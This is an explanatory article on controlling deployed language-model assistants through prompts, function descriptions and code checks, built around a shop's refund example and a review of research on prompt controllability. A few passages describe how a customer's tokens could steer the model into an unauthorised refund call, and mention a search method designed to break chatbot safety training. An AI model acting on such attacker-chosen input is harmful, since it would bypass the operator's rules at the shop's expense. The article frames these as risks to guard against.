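# Prompt engineering as a way to control language models: instructions, examples and function calls in deployed assistants

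## What a deployed assistant reads before it answers

Prompt engineering means writing the text that a language model receives before it answers, in order to get a particular behaviour from it. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. ChatGPT and the help windows on many shops' websites run on such models. Most companies that deploy an assistant rent a model from a supplier and control it by writing instructions, worked examples, a standing set of rules and descriptions of the programs the model may use. The prompt is all the text that a model receives before it produces its next piece of output.

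Prompt engineering is attractive because anyone who can write a paragraph can change an assistant's behaviour in a minute, without collecting data or paying for training. But unlike a line of code, an instruction to a model is not always carried out, and nobody can tell from its wording alone how often the model will follow it.

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, usually written P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). A program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Prompting changes only the text, while fine-tuning, which is further training, changes the weights.

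*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference between prompting and fine-tuning with a list of numbers. When the prompt contains the numbers from 1 to 63, the model gives a very high probability to 64 as the next item. A model fine-tuned on the same list does not give 64 a high probability at the start of a new text, though it will follow the counting if the list continues. In the paper's notation, a model prompted with C computes P(X | C), the probability of a text X given C, so the prompt's effect lasts only as long as the prompt stays in the text. Fine-tuning on C changes P(X) itself.

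The same prompt can also lead to different answers on different runs, because the program usually draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. In its guide *Prompt engineering*, OpenAI calls the output non-deterministic for this reason and recommends that developers build tests for their prompts.

### One request, written four ways

Take a shop that sells kitchenware online and wants an assistant to handle refunds. The shop has two rules: the assistant may refund orders up to 30 days old, and it must ask the customer for confirmation first. A customer bought a kettle 12 days ago, finds that it leaks and wants the money back. The plainest way to put this to a model is to state the task and nothing else:

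```
A shop refunds orders up to 30 days old. It asks the customer for
confirmation before any refund. An order is 12 days old. The customer
has requested a refund but has not confirmed it. What is the next step?
```

This is a zero-shot prompt, which means that it contains no worked examples. The right continuation is a request for confirmation. A 3-shot prompt for the same task adds three solved cases and leaves the fourth open:

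```
A shop refunds orders up to 30 days old. It asks the customer for
confirmation before any refund. Give the next step.

8 days old, refund requested, not confirmed -> ask for confirmation
45 days old, refund requested, not confirmed -> decline
20 days old, refund requested, confirmed -> issue the refund
12 days old, refund requested, not confirmed ->
```

An N-shot prompt includes N worked examples, and is called few-shot when N is small. The terms come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's model GPT-3. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 examples, because that was how many fitted into GPT-3's context window, the 2,048 tokens it could take in at once. Despite the word "Learners" in the title, the examples don't change the model's weights, and Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether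 the model learns a new task from them or only recognises one it saw in training.

Examples and instructions also carry different information. Without the first two sentences of the 3-shot prompt, the three cases would fit a limit of 25 or 40 days as well as one of 30. But they show the form of the answer, a short phrase after an arrow, better than a description would.

Both prompts pose a single question about a single order. A deployed assistant has to deal with whatever the next customer types, so the shop needs rules that stand ahead of every conversation. These go into a system prompt:

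```
You are the customer assistant of an online kitchenware shop.
Be brief and polite.

A deployed assistant reads its instructions before it answers a customer. For example, the instructions might allow it to refund orders up to 30 days old and require it to decline older ones. They might also require it to name the item and the amount and ask the customer to confirm before it issues a refund.

Order on file: no. 4417, kettle, 38.00 euros, placed 12 days ago.
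```

The customer never sees the system prompt and writes only "The kettle I ordered leaks. I want my money back." The shop's software fills in the last line of the prompt for each conversation. The layout is fairly typical. OpenAI advises developers to begin with the assistant's identity, followed by instructions, then examples, and to put such background data at the end.

So far the assistant can talk about refunds but can't make one. For that the shop has to tell the model about a function, a piece of the shop's software that does the job, and it does so by means of a function description, which consists of a name, an explanation in plain language and a list of parameters:

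```
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refunds one order in full. Use only for orders up
     to 30 days old, and only after the customer has confirmed.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "The order number, e.g. 4417"
      }
    },
    "required": ["order_id"]
  }
}
```

The brackets and quotation marks follow JSON, a common format for passing data between programs. But the most important part of the description, the explanation of when to use the function, is ordinary prose, like the system prompt.

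### How the parts become one text

The shop now has a system prompt, a function description and a message from a customer, and the model takes a single sequence of tokens. A chat template does the joining. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from a company that hosts openly available models, has the details. The developer hands over a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant) and a content, and the template writes them one after another with special tokens in between, which mark where a message begins and whose it is. For the kettle the sequence runs like this:

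1. a marker that opens the system message
2. the description of issue_refund
3. the shop's system prompt, with the data on order 4417
4. a marker that closes the system message, and another that opens the user's
5. the customer's two sentences about the kettle
6. a marker that closes the user's message
7. a marker that opens the assistant's reply

The model continues from there. Without the final marker, some models go on writing the customer's message instead of answering it, since that too is a plausible continuation. Developers can also write the first few characters of the reply themselves, such as the opening bracket of a JSON object. The model carries on from those characters, so the answer is more likely to come out in the right format.

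Function descriptions enter the sequence as text, like everything else. OpenAI's *Function calling* states that the company's interface inserts them into the system message, in a syntax the model has been trained on, and that they count towards the length of the prompt and the bill. Anthropic's *Define tools* says that the interface to Claude models likewise builds one system prompt from the function definitions, some settings and any system prompt the developer has supplied. In a template Anthropic has published, the definitions come first and the developer's text follows, as in the list above.

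Markers in the text indicate the roles, and they work because of training. *A Roadmap for Tamed Interactions with Large Language Models* (Scotti, Keim and colleagues, 2025) explains that suppliers usually fine-tune a model on many conversations with the same layout of a system message, a user's message and a response. The model learns from these which part normally follows another. Markers differ between models, even between two that started from the same weights. Hugging Face gives the example of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which both descend from one base model, and warns that either would perform drastically worse with the other's markers. Suppliers also train models to give a system prompt priority over a user's message, though how reliably models do so is a separate question.

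A model keeps no memory of its own from one request to the next, so each time the customer writes, the shop's software or the supplier's has to give the model the entire conversation again, including the rules. A developer can lose instructions without noticing. OpenAI's interface has a separate field for instructions, and it also lets developers carry the earlier conversation forward. OpenAI notes that doing so does not carry forward the instructions that field held in earlier rounds. If a shop put its 30-day rule there and sent it only with the first message, the assistant would not have the rule from the second message on.

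### The function-call loop

Suppose the model has named the kettle and the 38 euros and asked for confirmation, as it should. The customer replies, "Yes, please." Two programs, the model and the shop's own software, then take turns.

The shop's software sends the model the whole text, now longer by two messages. This time the model, instead of a reply to the customer, produces a function call, a piece of structured output that names issue_refund and gives the argument order_id as 4417. Nothing has happened to anybody's money yet. The shop's software reads the call, runs the function with that argument and gets back a result, perhaps the word "refunded" and an amount. It adds the result to the text, with a label that ties it to the call, and sends the whole thing to the model again. The model continues from there, most likely with a sentence telling the customer that the money is on its way.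 Had the task needed another function, it could have produced another call, and the loop would have gone round once more. (Function calls also go by the name of tool calls.)

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes tool use as a contract in which the model never runs anything itself. The model emits a request, and a program carries it out.

Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *OpaqueToolsBench*, put the same loop into symbols, and the notation brings out something that is easy to miss in prose. They describe each tool by four things: a name n, documentation d, parameters p and the executable function e. Given a user's query q, the model M draws its output s from

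s ~ P_M( s | q, (n₁, d₁, p₁), …, (nₖ, dₖ, pₖ) )

If s contains a call to tool i with certain arguments, the system computes the result rᵢ = eᵢ(arguments) and appends it, and the model continues from the longer text. When the model produces the call, its input includes the tool's name, explanation and parameter list, but not the code eᵢ. If the shop's programmers cut the refund period to 14 days and forget to change the description, the model will go on calling the function for orders that are 20 days old. The change will show up in the model's input only if the result contains an error message.

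### Asking and enforcing

The split between the model and the program that runs its calls gives the shop two places for its 30-day rule. So far the rule stands in the system prompt and in the function description, which means that the shop asks for the behaviour. It could also write the rule into the function:

```
def issue_refund(order_id):
    order = find_order(order_id)
    if order.age_in_days > 30:
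        return "Refused: order is older than 30 days"
    if not order.customer_pressed_confirm:
        return "Refused: customer has not confirmed"
    pay_back(order)
    return "Refunded"
```

With these lines in place it hardly matters, as far as the money goes, what the model writes. A customer may talk it into calling issue_refund for an order from last year, and the function will return a refusal. The confirmation comes from a button on the shop's page, so the model cannot supply it by mistake either. (This assumes that the code is free of bugs and that the model has no other route to the payment system.)

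Text in a prompt makes the desired continuation more probable and usually makes undesired ones less so, but it doesn't guarantee the result. Scotti and colleagues give the realistic example of a model that writes a call to an outside program and omits a closing parenthesis. Worked examples in the prompt make this error less common. Scotti and colleagues call such techniques "palliatives" because they reduce the chance of an error without ruling it out, and they say much the same of fine-tuning.

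OpenAI generally advises developers to use code wherever it can do the job. If an application already knows the order number, OpenAI suggests leaving that parameter out of the refund function and having the application supply it from its own records, so the model can't get it wrong. OpenAI also recommends a strict mode that forces every call to fit the declared parameters. This mode uses constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the required format. For the shop, strict mode would guarantee that the order_id is a string, but not that it belongs to an order less than 30 days old.

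Checks in code also have limits. The check inside issue_refund controls payments, but an assistant mostly produces text. It may still tell the owner of a 45-day-old blender that a refund is coming, and the function can't prevent this because it runs only when the model calls it. The shop has no simple way to program a test for much of the assistant's tone, accuracy, promises and omissions, so it relies on instructions in the prompt.

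### One right answer and every answer

Much advice on prompting is for people who want one good answer, such as a summary or a working piece of code, and can reword the prompt until they get it. A prompt that succeeds four times out of five is excellent for that purpose, because the person reads every result and discards the failures.

The shop, by contrast, writes its prompt once, and that prompt has to govern conversations that nobody at the shop will read before the customer does. If the assistant handles 10,000 refund requests a month and gets 99% of them right, it gets 100 wrong, and some of those 100 customers may have been trying to cause the error. The shop therefore needs to consider a rate, and two rates are easily confused.

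The compliance rate is the share of checked instructions, or of test cases, in which the model followed the instruction. The all-rules rate is the share of answers that break none of the rules in the prompt. Suppose the shop checks 100 answers to which both of its rules apply, and finds 10 breaches of the age limit and 10 refunds without confirmation. The model followed 180 of the 200 instructions checked, so the compliance rate is 90%. The all-rules rate is also 90% if the same 10 answers broke both rules, but 80% if 20 different answers broke one rule each.

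The gap between the compliance rate and the share of answers that follow every rule is small with two rules but widens quickly as rules are added. If k rules apply to every answer and the compliance rate is c, that share can be anywhere from 1 − k(1 − c), or zero if that is negative, up to c. With ten rules and a compliance rate of 95%, it is between 50% and 95%. If breaches were independent, it would be 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. A supplier could therefore truthfully report that a model follows 95% of instructions even though four answers in ten break at least one.

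Researchers measure instruction following in two ways, which makes their results look further apart than they are. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), a review of this research, describes one test, IFScale, that measures the share of instructions a model fulfils, and another, by Eliav, that counts the answers without a single violation. The measure that matters depends on the use. A product description that should mention ten features is fine with nine, while a refund answer that respects the age limit but skips the confirmation is wrong.

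### How models came to follow prompts

An instruction on its own was a rather weak way to control the first models that people prompted. Before 2020, developers usually fine-tuned a language model on thousands of examples of a task. Brown and colleagues showed with GPT-3 that a few dozen examples in the prompt could sometimes work nearly as well. GPT-3 generally did better with examples than with an instruction alone, so early prompting was largely a matter of choosing examples.

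In 2021 Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used the same technique for something broader than a task. They tried to make an ordinary language model act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant by putting 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, before whatever the user typed. In each conversation, an assistant gives polite and accurate help. Two team members wrote the conversations without much planning, before any tests existed. The team then wrote about 200 test questions, each with a better and a worse answer, and checked how often models of different sizes favoured the better one. The prompt improved the scores, especially for larger models. Scores rose even on the questions about harm, although none of the conversations showed an assistant refusing a harmful request. The models apparently picked up the assistant's character from the examples and applied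 it to cases the examples did not cover.

Small models wrote worse computer code with the long prompt, whereas the two largest wrote somewhat better code. The team did not think that prompting would be enough, because they worried that a prompt can only bring out an imitation of something in the training data. An assistant that imitates a helpful person may well imply that it can book a flight, because helpful people can, and an honest assistant would have to know that it can't. The team used a small number of its own tests, so the scores are not very informative now. A second experiment in the same paper, on a method they named context distillation, has stayed more useful. They trained a model to give, without the prompt, the same probabilities that the original model gave with it, which moved most of the prompt's effect into the weights. On many of the tests the new model did about as well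 as the prompted one, though people who talked to both slightly preferred the prompted one, choosing it about 53% of the time.

Other groups were meanwhile training models to follow instructions in general. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, suspected that zero-shot prompts, which contain no examples, worked badly because they looked so unlike the web pages models had trained on. At Google they took 62 existing datasets, wrote about ten plain-language instructions for each (such as "Translate this sentence"), and fine-tuned a model of 137 billion weights on the mixture. To test for a general ability, they sorted the datasets into twelve kinds of task and tested the model only on kinds left out of its training. The resulting model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither was given examples.

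When the researchers fine-tuned the model on the same data without the instructions, it did substantially worse on new tasks, so the gain did not come merely from practice on many tasks. In models with 8 billion weights or fewer, fine-tuning with instructions lowered performance on unfamiliar tasks. It also mostly made no useful difference on exercises already phrased as sentences to complete, where an instruction adds little.

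Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, worked on the same problem at OpenAI, using requests from actual customers. They pointed out that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from doing what a user asks. They trained GPT-3 to follow instructions in three steps. First, hired labellers wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on these. Labellers then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a second model to predict the rankings. Finally, the team trained the first model by reinforcement learning, with the second model's predictions as its reward. Labellers preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt 71% of the time. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT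 with 1.3 billion weights to the GPT-3 with 175 billion.

To start the InstructGPT project, labellers had to write instructions themselves, because customers of the ordinary GPT-3 seldom sent any. Presumably those customers had found that instructions were not much use. Instructions worked better with InstructGPT, though the team noted that it still sometimes failed to follow them.

Function calls went through a similar change. Under the method in Anthropic's *Legacy tool use*, developers described their functions in the prompt itself, and the model had to interpret them as best it could. On 13 June 2023 OpenAI added function calling to its commercial interface. Willison (2023), a programmer who logs such releases, described the procedure that day. The developer sends descriptions in JSON, the model returns a call, and the developer's code runs it and passes back the result. The kettle refund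 follows these steps, and so, in outline, does OpenAI's current guide, whose examples run on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Terra. OpenAI had also fine-tuned the models to detect when a function was needed and to answer in matching JSON, according to a company statement quoted by Tech.co at the time.

Today's assistants have all had a great deal of training of this sort. When the shop writes "ask the customer to confirm", the model does so because its supplier trained it to follow such instructions. The prompt selects a behaviour that earlier training made available and tied to words in that position. A supplier that retrains its model can therefore change a prompt's effect even when the wording stays the same. OpenAI tells developers that even two versions of one model can respond differently to the same text, and advises them to fix the exact version they use and rerun their tests before moving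 to a new one.

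## What theory says a prompt can and cannot do

In mathematical work on prompting, theorists usually treat the model as fixed and study what different inputs can make it do. Some of their results look contradictory. They have proved that a single model can compute anything a computer can, given the right prompt, but also that a given model cannot do some tasks with only two examples, whatever the prompt.

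### The reachable set

Control engineers work out which states a system, such as an aircraft, can reach through an input, such as the position of its rudder. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to language models. The state of the system is the text so far. The controller cannot change one part of that text, the imposed state x₀, but can put a prompt u in front of it. The model then continues from the two together. For the kitchenware shop, u would be the system prompt and x₀ the customer's message about the kettle.

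To keep the mathematics manageable, Bhargava and colleagues mostly assume that the program always picks the most probable token, so the same text always leads to the same output. An output y is reachable from x₀ if some prompt makes the model produce it. With a limit of k tokens on the prompt, the reachable set is

Rₖ(x₀) = { y : some prompt u of at most k tokens makes the model output y after u and x₀ }

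A model is fully controllable if every output is reachable from every x₀. Nobody can check that for all possible texts, so Bhargava and colleagues also define a statistical version. Take a collection of pairs, each with a text x₀ and a wanted output y. The model is k-ε controllable on this collection if

Pr[ y is not in Rₖ(x₀) ] ≤ ε

For instance, with k = 10 and ε = 0.03, a prompt of ten tokens or fewer exists for at least 97% of the pairs.

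Their theorem concerns self-attention, the component through which the positions in a text exchange information. For each position, a self-attention layer computes a weighted average of vectors that stand for the tokens. Suppose the layer's output at the customer's tokens ought to be Y\*. Take the output that the layer gives without any prompt, and split it into a part that points along Y\* and a part at right angles to it. The prompt has to cancel the part at right angles, and each of its k tokens can contribute only so much. No prompt of k tokens can produce Y\* if, at any position i,

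‖ part of output i at right angles to Y\* ‖ > k · γᵢ

where γᵢ depends on x₀, on the layer's weights and on how large the vectors of the prompt may be. The threshold rises with k, so the theorem excludes fewer outputs for longer prompts. It covers one layer, and while it can prove an output unreachable, it can't prove that one is reachable.

For whole models, the team had to search for prompts. They took 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikitext, a standard test collection, and looked for a prompt of up to ten tokens that would make the model produce the actual next token. On three models of the time (Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b), the search succeeded more than 97% of the time. It succeeded at least 85% of the time when the target was one of the 75 tokens the model already ranked highest. When the team drew targets evenly from the whole ranking, the success rate for Falcon-7b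 fell to 46%. Still, a prompt of four tokens or fewer sometimes turned one of the least probable tokens into the most probable. All these success rates are minimums, since a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt exists. They also cover only a single token of output, so they don't show how well a prompt can control a whole conversation.

### From one message to every message

In these tests the search could come up with a new prompt for each passage. The shop has to write its prompt before the customer types anything. The two situations differ in the order of two phrases:

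- for every message there is a prompt that makes the answer right
- there is a prompt that makes the answer right for every message

The shop needs the second statement, and it does not follow from the first. Imagine a model for which only two prompts exist:

| | Customer who has not confirmed | Customer who has confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | asks for confirmation (right) | asks again (wrong) |
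| Prompt 2 | issues the refund (wrong) | issues the refund (right) |

For each customer, some prompt produces the right answer, so the model is perfectly controllable on these two cases in the sense of Bhargava and colleagues. But neither prompt produces the right answer for both customers.

Real models accept far more than two prompts, but a count shows that the gap remains. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, or 2¹⁶, so there are roughly 2¹⁶⁰ prompts of up to ten tokens. Suppose the shop has 161 test messages and each needs a yes or a no. There are 2¹⁶¹ ways to assign the answers, and each prompt produces only one of them, so about half of the assignments have no prompt at all. For any single message, meanwhile, two prompts are enough to make both answers reachable. (The 30-day rule is much more orderly than most of those 2¹⁶¹ assignments, so the count doesn't show that the rule lacks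 a prompt.)

The newer work in this line gives measurements that a developer could repeat. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, extended the theory to conversations of several rounds. They separate reachability, which concerns one opening of a conversation, from controllability, which concerns all of them. Their method is to sample inputs and record which kinds of output appear. If there are N kinds, then

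m ≥ max( N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p) )

runs are enough to turn up every kind that has a probability of at least p, with confidence 1 − δ. For ten kinds of output, with p and δ both at 5%, that comes to 104 runs. The formula needs no knowledge of the model's inner workings.

Cheng and colleagues asked three models with 3 to 4 billion weights for stories with a given formality on a scale from 0 to 1, and told the model after each attempt how far off it was. Without worked examples, none of the three covered the whole scale within five rounds from at least 90% of the openings. With five examples in the request, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B did, but SmolLM3-3B didn't. Covering the scale means only that every degree of formality comes out for some request, so a request for 0.3 may still produce 0.6. Feedback often made the models overshoot. Without examples, a Qwen model with 14 billion weights missed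 the requested value by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random formality. Gemma3-4B, however, was almost perfect at producing an even or an odd number on request.

Cheng and colleagues warn that their guarantees hold only for the openings, inputs and measure that the tester chose. Their definition of controllability also lets the input differ from one opening to the next, so even a perfect score would not guarantee the shop a single prompt that works for every opening. In their 2026 review, *When control meets large language models*, Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues describe this young field as fragmented and lacking a unified framework.

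### A prompt as evidence about the task

Reachability is about which outputs a prompt can produce, and leaves open why prompts work at all. One explanation starts from the training text. A web page of short biographies tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, again and again. To predict such a page well, a model has to work out from its first lines what sort of page it is. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, suggested that worked examples in a prompt set off the same inference. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the model infers a pattern from names to nationalities and continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". As a formula, with a sum over the tasks the model has picked up in training:

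P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | task, prompt) · P(task | prompt)

Suppose there are only two possible tasks. The wanted one has a prior probability of 0.1, and each example is four times as likely under it as under the other. The odds in favor of the wanted task start at 1 to 9, and by Bayes' rule each example multiplies them by four.

| Examples | Odds | Probability of the wanted task |
|---|---|---|
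| 0 | 1 : 9 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 4 : 9 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 16 : 9 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 64 : 9 | 0.88 |

If the two tasks call for different answers, a program that samples its output would still give the wrong one about 12% of the time after three examples, while one that always takes the most probable answer would be right from the second example on. If the prior is zero, the odds stay at zero however many times they are multiplied by four.

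The factor of four matters as much as the number of examples. The cases in the shop's 3-shot prompt fit limits of 25, 30 and 40 days equally well, so the factor is one and the odds between those limits don't change. Adding an example of a 35-day order with the answer "decline" would rule out the limit of 40.

Few-shot prompts differ from ordinary text because they join unrelated examples, as when a prompt jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" in a way no biography would. Xie and colleagues proved that the most probable answer still becomes the right one as examples accumulate, provided that the information each example carries about the task outweighs the error these joins introduce. The proof assumes that the training text comes from a mixture of simple random processes, that the model has learned this mixture exactly, and that the task belongs to it. When they trained small models on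 artificial text of this kind containing five patterns, accuracy rose with more and longer examples. Examples didn't help on patterns that were missing from the training text.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) shows that a prompt can make an ideal Bayesian predictor perform as well as possible on a single target task if the task's prior probability is above zero. A long enough run of tokens then narrows the predictor down to that task. The guarantee does not hold for tasks that need behaviour unlike anything in training, and it can fail when the target is a mixture of tasks.

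An experiment with coin flips illustrates the point about mixtures. Genewein and colleagues trained small networks on sequences from coins of every possible bias, then tried to prompt them to predict a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. After h heads in n flips, an ideal predictor with this training puts the chance of heads at (h + 1)/(n + 2). Six flips can therefore bring it to 0.125 or 0.25, but not to 0.2, and none of the 64 six-flip prompts made the networks optimal. A soft prompt, which is a series of tuned vectors that match no actual token, did. The team then changed the target to a coin that was equally likely to have a 20% or an 80% chance of heads. No prompt of any type reached the best performance, not even a soft prompt of 25 vectors, but some forms of fine-tuning did. More flips only concentrate the predictor's estimate around one bias, so no sequence of flips can keep both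 20% and 80% likely while ruling out everything in between.

Researchers disagree about how far real language models behave like this. Genewein and colleagues concede that limited data and imperfect training will make models depart from the ideal, though they expect better models to come closer to it. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on predictive modelling, reports work from the same year that reached the opposite conclusion. When a Bayesian predictor adds invented examples to a list whose order is irrelevant, its forecast should stay the same on average, and the language models in that work failed this test. The Bayesian account explains why an unusual request needs more evidence than a common one, but the shop cannot use it to calculate a compliance rate, because nobody can look up a deployed model's prior for "refund up to 30 days, after confirmation".

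### What attention lets a prompt change

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, derived limits from the model's machinery instead. Write oᵢ for the output of an attention layer at position i of the customer's message when there is no prompt. With a prompt in front, the output becomes

oᵢ′ = (1 − aᵢ) · oᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · vⱼ

where vⱼ is the vector at the prompt's position j, aᵢⱼ is the share of attention it receives, and aᵢ is the sum of these shares. The prompt scales down what was there and adds something of its own. If "kettle" got twice as much attention as "leaks" before, it still gets twice as much, though both may now get less. From this Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts can bring out or combine skills a model already has, but cannot teach it a task that needs a new pattern of attention.

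*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) contains a proof that the limits of prefixes, which are tuned vectors inserted into every layer, also apply to prompts. In a model that reads from left to right, the internal values at the prompt's positions depend only on the prompt, so they are the same whatever the user writes next. The rest of the text interacts with them exactly as it would with a prefix that had those values.

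*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) disputes part of this. In its experiments, prefixes changed attention a great deal, and longer prefixes changed it more, even though the models performed badly. Both findings can be true, because a long prefix can draw attention away from the message as a whole without changing how the remaining attention is divided within it. That division is also fixed only as long as a layer's inputs are. The second layer receives vectors that the prompt has already altered in the first, so it may well spread its attention differently. For a deep model, "no new attention patterns" is therefore a looser limit than the formula for one layer suggests.

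*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) describes a dataset of two examples that share a token, which a one-layer model with fixed weights cannot learn through any tuned prompt. This is the smallest version of the shop's problem, because one prompt has to suit both inputs.

### Prompts as programs

On the side of unlimited power stands a theorem by Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*. They proved that prompting is Turing-complete, meaning that it can express any computation a computer can carry out:

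there is one model such that, for every computable function, there is a prompt such that, for every input, the model works out the function's value

Here a single prompt governs every input. Qiu and colleagues designed a simple machine with two tapes of zeros and ones and a handful of instructions, such as "move left on tape A", "write 1" and "jump if this cell is 0". The prompt is a program for this machine, written in an alphabet of 23 tokens. The researchers worked out weights by hand that make the model run the program, writing each step as text and reconstructing the contents of the tapes from the steps so far. One of their prompts checks whether the brackets in a sequence match.

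This model is untrained, and its arithmetic is exact. A fixed encoder turns each input bit into the machine steps that would have written it on the tape, which keeps the input from acting as a program. A user who could write the tokens directly could insert false steps, and the model would treat them as part of its own record. In a deployed assistant, customers write into the same sequence of tokens as the shop, and only markers separate their text from the shop's.

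The positive and negative theorems are compatible because they hold different things fixed:

| Work | Weights | What one prompt has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | built by hand to run programs | compute a function for every input | a prompt always exists |
| Bhargava and colleagues | trained, then fixed | produce one token after one text | search usually finds a prompt for likely tokens |
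| Genewein and colleagues | trained, then fixed | bring out a single task or a mixture | possible for a known single task, not for every mixture |
| Petrov and colleagues | trained, then fixed | produce a new pattern of attention | no prompt does it |

Qiu and colleagues chose weights that make their model a general-purpose computer. The shop rents a model whose weights somebody else has set, so their result is no evidence that a prompt can make the shop's model run any program.

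A theorem by Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, makes the comparison harder, because it lets the weights vary too. ("Hard" prompts consist of real tokens.) They proved that for some sets of queries, no model can be prompted into every possible set of answers if the prompt's length may grow only as a fixed power of the answer's. They point out that this doesn't contradict Qiu and colleagues, whose specially constructed model can write out any number of intermediate steps and attend to single positions. In the setting of Yu and colleagues, the model must answer without intermediate steps, and its attention always spreads over the whole text, so a very long prompt leaves the difference between two queries with too little influence on the answer. Past some length, a prompt that yields a given answer to one query yields the same answer to any other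 query that has the same length and last token. If the prompt is much shorter than the answer, its influence fades in the later parts of the answer. Yu and colleagues advise keeping the prompt in proportion to the answer, but their theorems don't give the lengths at which a commercial model would run into either problem.

### Finding a prompt and checking it

A suitable prompt is of little use to a developer who can't find it. Yu and colleagues proved that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, even for a single query with a single answer. Solutions to NP-complete problems can be checked quickly, but nobody knows a method that solves these problems quickly in every case. The proof uses models specially built to encode logic puzzles, so it concerns the worst case. Ordinary cases can be much easier, as the successful searches by Bhargava and colleagues showed.

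A found prompt also has to work on messages that weren't in the test. Yu and colleagues bound the difference between a prompt's success rate on N test cases and its rate on all cases of the same kind. With probability 1 − δ, for every prompt of up to L tokens from a vocabulary of T, the difference is at most

( √(8L · ln(T+1)) + √(0.5 · ln(1/δ)) ) / √N

For a system prompt of 100 tokens, a vocabulary of 65,536 and δ = 5%, the shop would need about 910,000 test cases to estimate its success rate to within ten percentage points. The number is so large because the bound covers every possible prompt, including one reworded until it passes those same tests. If the shop settles on its wording first and then draws fresh cases, it needs only 185 under the standard statistical bound (Hoeffding's inequality). Either way, the test messages have to be typical of what customers will write.

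### Rules in plain language

Nearly all of this work treats a prompt as a string of tokens and ignores its meaning. Bhargava and colleagues deliberately allowed meaningless strings, and for prompts of four tokens or more they borrowed a search method developed to break the safety training of chatbots. If such a search finds ten tokens that make a model output "confirm", we still don't know whether the sentence "Ask the customer to confirm" would do the same. That depends on how the supplier trained the model, which none of the theorems include. The Bayesian account comes closest, since it can treat an instruction as strong evidence for one task over others.

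A rule such as "Ask for confirmation before any refund" also differs from a target output, because it permits thousands of wordings. Which wordings it forbids depends on what the customer has already said. The shop's task is easier in that any permitted wording will do, but harder in that a single forbidden sentence anywhere in the conversation breaks the rule.

Bhargava and colleagues note that the controller's text can also come after the imposed text, as when a user writes to a model that already has a system prompt. The customer is then the controller, and the shop's rules are the imposed state. In this case a large reachable set is a risk for the shop, because a few well-chosen tokens from a customer might lead to a call to issue_refund for an order from last year. The team measured only prompts placed before the imposed text, so their percentages don't show how often such an attempt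 would succeed.

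## Experiments on instructions without examples

The shop can write its confirmation rule in many ways. "Ask the customer to confirm before any refund" and "Never issue a refund without the customer's confirmation" call for the same behaviour, and either can appear in a paragraph, a list or a table. A new employee would treat all these versions as one rule, but researchers have to test whether a model does, by running each version and counting how often the model follows it.

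### Wording and format

The most widely quoted figures come from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They changed only formatting details that shouldn't matter, such as whether a label is in capitals, what separates it from the text that follows, and whether the answer options have letters or Roman numerals. For each of 53 tasks with a fixed set of answers, they drew ten formats at random and compared accuracy under the best and worst. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, on LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. Formats that suited one model often didn't suit another. These results are for models from 2023 and earlier, and the prompts contained one or five worked examples as well as an instruction.

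Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that the scoring caused much of this. Researchers often score multiple-choice tests by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the options, as Sclar and colleagues mainly did, or by searching the answer for a fixed pattern. A model that gives the right answer in an unexpected form then gets no credit. Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six test sets with 12 prompt templates each, and scored the answers both in the usual way and with a second model, the judge, that compared each answer with the correct one. On the ARC-Challenge test set, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point.

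A judge isn't always necessary. For mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues used a program that simplifies formulas before comparing them, and its scores were about as stable as the judge's, so the main problem is careless scoring.

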